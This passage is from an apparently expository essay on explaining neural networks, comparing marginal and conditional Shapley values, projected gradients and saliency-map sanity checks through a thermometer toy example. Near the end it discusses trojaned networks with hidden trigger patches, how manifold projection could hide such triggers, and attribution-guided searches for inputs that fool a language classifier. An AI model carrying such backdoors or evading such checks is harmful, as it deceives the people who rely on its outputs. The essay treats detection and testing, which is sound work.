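The corrected latent methods often produced realistic images that still showed the original animal but were classified as another one. These are on-manifold adversarial examples, and a density term cannot rule them out because they are probable images. The robust features can rule them out, but they come from a different network than the one being explained. A realistic image of a cat that the classifier labels a dog is a failed counterfactual by Zaher and colleagues' standard, but it accurately shows how the classifier behaves.

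## What does an explanation confined to the data leave out?

An explanation confined to the data leaves out how a model responds to inputs unlike its training examples. It can also attribute importance to features that the model never uses. Suppose a room has two thermometers whose readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have always been equal. Model A outputs $x_1$, and Model B outputs $x_1 + 10(x_1 - x_2)$. As long as the thermometers agree, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero and the two models give the same output.

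The gradients of models A and B are $(1, 0)$ and $(11, -10)$. All the data lie on the line $x_1 = x_2$, so the only tangent direction is $(1, 1)$. Projecting a gradient onto it replaces both entries with their average, so both gradients become $(0.5, 0.5)$. This gives half the credit to a thermometer that A doesn't use, and it hides a serious weakness in B, which is very sensitive to differences between the thermometers. If the first thermometer drifts up by 0.1 and the second drifts down by 0.1, A's output changes by 0.1 and B's by 2.1, but the projected gradient predicts no change in either.

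The projected gradient still correctly predicts how the models behave on the data. If the room warms by 0.1, both outputs rise by 0.1. The models' gradients differ only in the component that projection discards, which has a length of 0.7 for A and 14.8 for B. Reporting that length next to the map would alert the reader to B's weakness.

A model's behaviour off the data manifold can make explanations misleading without changing its predictions on the data, and researchers have proposed projection onto the manifold as a defence. But model B's off-manifold behaviour is a real property of the model, and anyone who relies on its output would want to know about it.

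### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Researchers have debated this trade-off mainly for Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much the expected output changes when one input becomes known, averaged over every order in which the inputs could become known. The calculation requires an assumption about the inputs that are still unknown. If $S$ is the set of known inputs, the two usual choices for the expected output are

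$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] .$$

The marginal version samples the unknown inputs from their usual distribution, regardless of the known inputs' values. The conditional version samples only values that occur together with the known ones, so the completed inputs stay within the data distribution.

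Suppose both thermometers read 21 and their long-run average is 20. Before any reading is known, model A's expected output is 20. In the marginal version, learning $x_1$ raises it to 21 and learning $x_2$ changes nothing, so the Shapley values are 1 and 0. In the conditional version, either reading reveals the other. The first reading learned raises the expected output to 21 and the second adds nothing, so each gets 0.5 when averaged over both orders. For model B, the marginal values are 11 and −10, and the conditional values are again 0.5 each. In this example, the marginal values equal the gradient and the conditional values equal the projected gradient.

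### The case for being true to the model

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) used model A, with inputs of 0 or 1, as a counterexample to conditional values. The model ignores $x_2$, so they consider any credit for $x_2$ a mistake.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the quantities in the world from the numbers entered into the program. Those numbers cause the program's output, regardless of how the real quantities influence one another. We can type a different number for $x_2$ without touching the thermometer, and the other inputs then keep their usual distribution. The marginal version describes this intervention. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the software package SHAP, had defined their values with the conditional version and used the marginal one as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the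 right definition, and that more accurate estimates of the conditional version would make the explanations worse.

### The case for being true to the data

The marginal version often combines parts of different examples. For a handwritten digit, it keeps some pixels and takes the rest from another digit, which produces an image nobody would write. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) objects that a network's behaviour on such images is uncontrolled, so an explanation that depends on it may be wrong.

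They tested this on 10,000 artificial points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were noisy copies of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1%, the first five features copied the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard outlier detector, classified every point correctly, so an explanation of an outlier should rank those five features highest. The marginal values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers at low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional values failed far less often.

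A defender of marginal values could reply that the expected answer in this test is a fact about the data. Many of the splices broke the same correlations, so the forest was right to rate them as outliers. The marginal values described the forest's behaviour accurately, but they explain poorly what was unusual about each outlier, because they compared it with inputs that were often outliers themselves.

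Frye and colleagues also compared two networks that predicted income from census data and agreed on 98.5% of people. The marginal value for sex was zero in one of them, but the conditional explanations of the two networks were similar. They regard the conditional result as correct, since two networks that make the same predictions about real people have the same bias. But the conditional values don't show whether a network reads a person's sex directly or infers it from other answers. An engineer who has to repair the network needs to know which it does, even if the difference matters little to the people affected.

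Both sides accept that two models with the same behaviour should get the same explanation. Janzing and colleagues apply this principle, called implementation invariance, to models that agree on all possible inputs, while Frye and colleagues apply it to models that agree on the data, as A and B do. Morcos and Leavitt write in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that whether an explanation should distinguish such models depends on what the researcher wants to know.

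### Objections to both

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that marginal and conditional Shapley values both have serious problems. Marginal values depend on inputs outside the data distribution, and conditional values require an additional model of how the inputs are related. Errors in that model become errors in the explanation, even if the classifier is simple.

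*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using knowledge of why the inputs are correlated. The causal values equal the marginal ones if two inputs agree because of a common cause, and the conditional ones if each input influences the other. The thermometers agree because they measure the same air, so model A's causal values would be 1 and 0. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph also agree largely because the same object and light produced them. By this reasoning, the marginal version would be the better choice for most images, although it depends on unrealistic splices.

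### Which purposes favour which answer

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application. One of their examples is explaining to applicants why a bank refused them a loan. For this case, they trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set each applicant's features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked feature. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking.

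This result was almost inevitable. In a linear model with weights $\beta$ and average inputs $\mu$, the marginal value of feature $i$ is

$$\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i) ,$$

which is exactly how far the output falls when that feature is set to its average. The test confirms that marginal values describe the model, but not that following them would make an applicant more likely to repay.

In an example from scientific discovery, Chen and colleagues took data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero and tends to pick only a few genes from a correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit over the whole group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did.

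However, marginal values were about as effective when Chen and colleagues replaced the lasso with an elastic net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours. A researcher who wants an explanation to reflect the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation. For image classifiers, robust training is a comparable choice because it changes the gradient itself, leaving nothing for a density model to hide.

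Conditional values can also give credit to a feature that is not one of the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they included body mass index in the explanation, it received credit because it is correlated with the other features. Such credit would be an error in a description of the model, but it could help an auditor find out whether a model indirectly depends on an attribute that its developers excluded. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can do the same.

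| Purpose | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding bugs and fragile behaviour | True to the model | It reveals that model B fails when the thermometers disagree |
| Telling people which inputs would change a decision | True to the model | It credits only inputs that the model reads |
| Finding proxies for an excluded attribute | True to the data | It credits correlated inputs |
| Choosing genes for further study | True to the data | The model is only a means of studying the genes |
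| Showing which realistic changes affect the output | True to the data | It ignores changes that never occur |

Chen and colleagues think explanations that are true to the model are best for most applications, since the goal is usually to explain the model itself. Sarpong and Commey likewise associate marginal values with debugging and conditional values with predictive importance, and they recommend that every paper state which version it computes.

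*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, by Bordt and colleagues, takes a stricter view for images. It holds that an attribution without a meaningful relationship to the data is not an explanation, even if the model is highly sensitive to the pixels it marks. By that standard, the gradient $(11, -10)$ would hardly count as an explanation of model B, although it is the only vector in the example that reveals the fault.

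### Structure that comes from the density model

A density model can also determine what the explanation looks like. In the thermometer example, projection turns every gradient into a multiple of $(1, 1)$. Saliency maps are usually rescaled to a standard brightness, so every classifier of these two readings, trained or untrained, would get the same map.

The effect weakens as the number of tangent directions grows. Two unrelated random vectors in a $k$-dimensional space have a cosine similarity of typical size $1/\sqrt{k}$. The dataset of generated digits has 1,024 pixels and ten tangent directions, so projection raises the typical similarity from 0.03 to 0.32. Projected maps of unrelated networks will therefore resemble each other about ten times as strongly as the original gradients do.

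Latent gradients can make the resemblance much stronger, because they give more weight to the directions in which the generator changes the image most. If lighting changes the image most, as in the earlier example of lighting and the mouth, almost any gradient, even a random one, would produce a map of the lighting.

When Frye and colleagues explained a network trained on handwritten digits, conditional values showed the strokes clearly, while marginal values were fainter and more scattered. But the conditional values use a model learned from digits, which contains information about strokes whatever the network does, so the clearer map may partly reflect that model rather than the network.

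They also measured how well each version predicted the network's output from part of a digit. The mean squared error was 0.045 for splicing, 0.026 for a generative model and 0.012 for a network trained directly on this task. The conditional expectation is by definition the prediction with the smallest mean squared error, so these figures measure how accurately each method estimates it, but not whether the conditional expectation is the better explanation.

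### Randomisation tests

Comparing a trained network with a random one can show how much of a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests. In one, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

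The ordinary saliency map changed substantially in both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to make a coarse map. Guided Backprop, a variant of backpropagation that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave almost the same map with all the weights randomised. Its maps did change in the label test, but they still highlighted most of the digit. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop and GradCAM maps, was also insensitive to randomising the weights.

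In maps from integrated gradients and Input × Gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, because these methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values. However, the rank correlation between the maps' signed values and the original ones fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

An edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues explained the similarity with a tiny network that applies one 3 × 3 filter to the image, passes the results through a ReLU and adds them up. The derivative for a pixel depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. In a uniform area, every pixel has the same pattern of active ReLUs, so the derivative is the same throughout. The pattern changes at an edge, which makes the edge show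 up in the map even if the filter is random.

Passing these tests is not strong evidence that a map is useful. A picture of only the initial weights would pass the weight test, because new weights would change the picture. The saliency map may pass partly because of the same noise that makes it hard to read.

Failing a sanity check may not be conclusive either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results depend on the task. An image of a digit contains only the digit, so the correct map of a trained network may look much like the map of an untrained one. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy.

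Guided Backprop and the ordinary saliency map both highlighted the object relevant to each network, and both differed from the maps of an untrained network. The results were similar for pairs of photographs in which only one photograph determined the label. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to reject Guided Backprop and may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. They judged the maps by eye, and their results contrast with those on BlockMNIST, where saliency maps also highlighted the irrelevant block.

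### The same control for projected maps

The matching control for a density-based explanation applies the same projection to the gradient of an untrained network. If the resulting map looks as meaningful as the trained network's, the structure came from the density model. Replacing the classifier with an untrained one provides the same check for a denoiser or a counterfactual search.

Bordt and colleagues came close to running this control. They found that an untrained network's gradients aligned with the tangent space only at chance level and that even random tangent vectors looked structured, but they did not show the projected gradients. Those projections would probably look smooth and structured too, and an observer who relied on appearance might accept them as explanations. Bordt and colleagues therefore require an attribution to pass tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues as well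 as align with the data.

The comparison should use signed values as well as magnitudes. All tangent vectors at an image tend to be large at the same pixels, such as the edges of a digit's strokes, so maps of magnitudes will look alike even if the signed gradients are unrelated. Projection also raises the similarity expected by chance, from 0.03 to 0.32. The trained and untrained maps could therefore be moderately correlated even if the trained network's map depends strongly on what the network has learned.

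### Deletion and retraining

Many studies evaluate an attribution method by removing the inputs it ranks highest and measuring the effect. The result depends on what replaces the removed inputs. The table shows the outputs of the two thermometer models when both readings are 21, so each model originally outputs 21.

| Treatment of the removed reading | A without $x_1$ | A without $x_2$ | B without $x_1$ | B without $x_2$ |
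|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to the average, 20 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Copy the other thermometer | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Train a new model without it | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Setting a reading to the average shows which inputs the model uses, but the model then processes a pair of readings that has never occurred. Similarly, a photograph with grey patches is unlike the training data, so accuracy may fall because the patches are unfamiliar rather than because they cover something important. Deleting the least important pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret did, also creates unfamiliar images.

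A density model can fill the gap with realistic content, as in the second row. But if the remaining pixels reveal what is missing, the output won't change, and the removed pixels will seem to have had no effect.

Hooker and co-authors' remove-and-retrain benchmark trains a new network on the altered images so that they are familiar to it. As in Shah and colleagues' retraining experiment, the new network may learn from pixels that the original ignored. In the third row, a model trained without $x_1$ learns to use $x_2$, so the test does not reveal that model A depends entirely on $x_1$.

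Retraining therefore measures how much information the data contain, as do conditional Shapley values. Frye and colleagues demonstrated the connection by using survey answers about ten drugs to predict whether a person had taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the ten answers. The average gain in accuracy from adding an answer agreed with its conditional Shapley value in a single forest trained on all ten. This is expected of a good classifier, because its average prediction given some of the answers is close to the best possible prediction from those answers alone.

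The choice of test can therefore determine which explanations score better. Replacing inputs in a fixed model favours explanations true to the model, as in the loan experiment, whereas retraining favours those true to the data. The tangent-space ranking that beat every attribution method on the generated digits is an example of the latter. Bordt and colleagues expect its advantage to disappear when images also contain objects unrelated to the class.

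### Tests with a known answer

Artificial tasks can provide a correct answer that does not depend on deletion or on judgement by eye, but that answer may describe the data rather than the network. For example, Niwarthana and colleagues planted genetic variants in their artificial data. If an attribution fails to find those variants, the explanation may be wrong, or the network may not have learned to use them.

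Trojans come closer to providing a known fact about the network. A trojaned network gives a chosen answer whenever a trigger, such as a small patch, appears in the image. Casper and co-authors (2023) compared the maps of 16 attribution methods with the trigger's true position. Most methods usually beat an edge detector, but only one consistently beat a blank map. The measure was strict, because a map scored worse if it marked only part of the trigger, even if that part would have been enough to alert a person.

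Trojans also illustrate a danger of confining an explanation to the data. A density model trained only on ordinary photographs probably has no tangent direction that corresponds to the trigger. Projection would then remove the trigger from the saliency map, even though the trigger caused the network's output.

### Does attribution help anyone?

Clear maps can give people a false sense of understanding. Morcos and Leavitt point out that gradient methods naturally emphasise edges and that people find edges important, so a map may look right whatever the network is doing. They cite a 2017 experiment by Chandrasekaran and co-authors in which saliency maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures. In a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and co-authors, maps improved people's predictions only slightly.

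Some critics go further and argue that attribution has little practical use even when it is accurate. An attribution map shows which parts of one input affected the output. An engineer could often learn the same thing by running the network on suitable test images and looking for patterns in its errors. The map also gives little information about inputs very different from the one it explains.

This objection is especially serious for explanations confined to the data. Ordinary testing already shows how a network behaves on realistic inputs, but it would never reveal the difference between models A and B. Projection removes the part of the gradient that could have provided information beyond the test results.

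One reply is that a test set contains only the images someone collected. A generator can produce realistic images that are missing from it, and a counterfactual search can find the ones that change the prediction. Such an image is useful even if the density model supplied most of its structure, because one can check the prediction by running the network on it.

Attribution can also guide a search for failures. Ziegler and co-authors (2022) showed people which words most affected a language classifier's output, which helped them alter the text until the classifier made a mistake. The process took a lot of human effort and found only failures close to the original text. Still, it shows that an attribution can be useful without being a complete or attractive explanation, as long as someone tests what it suggests.
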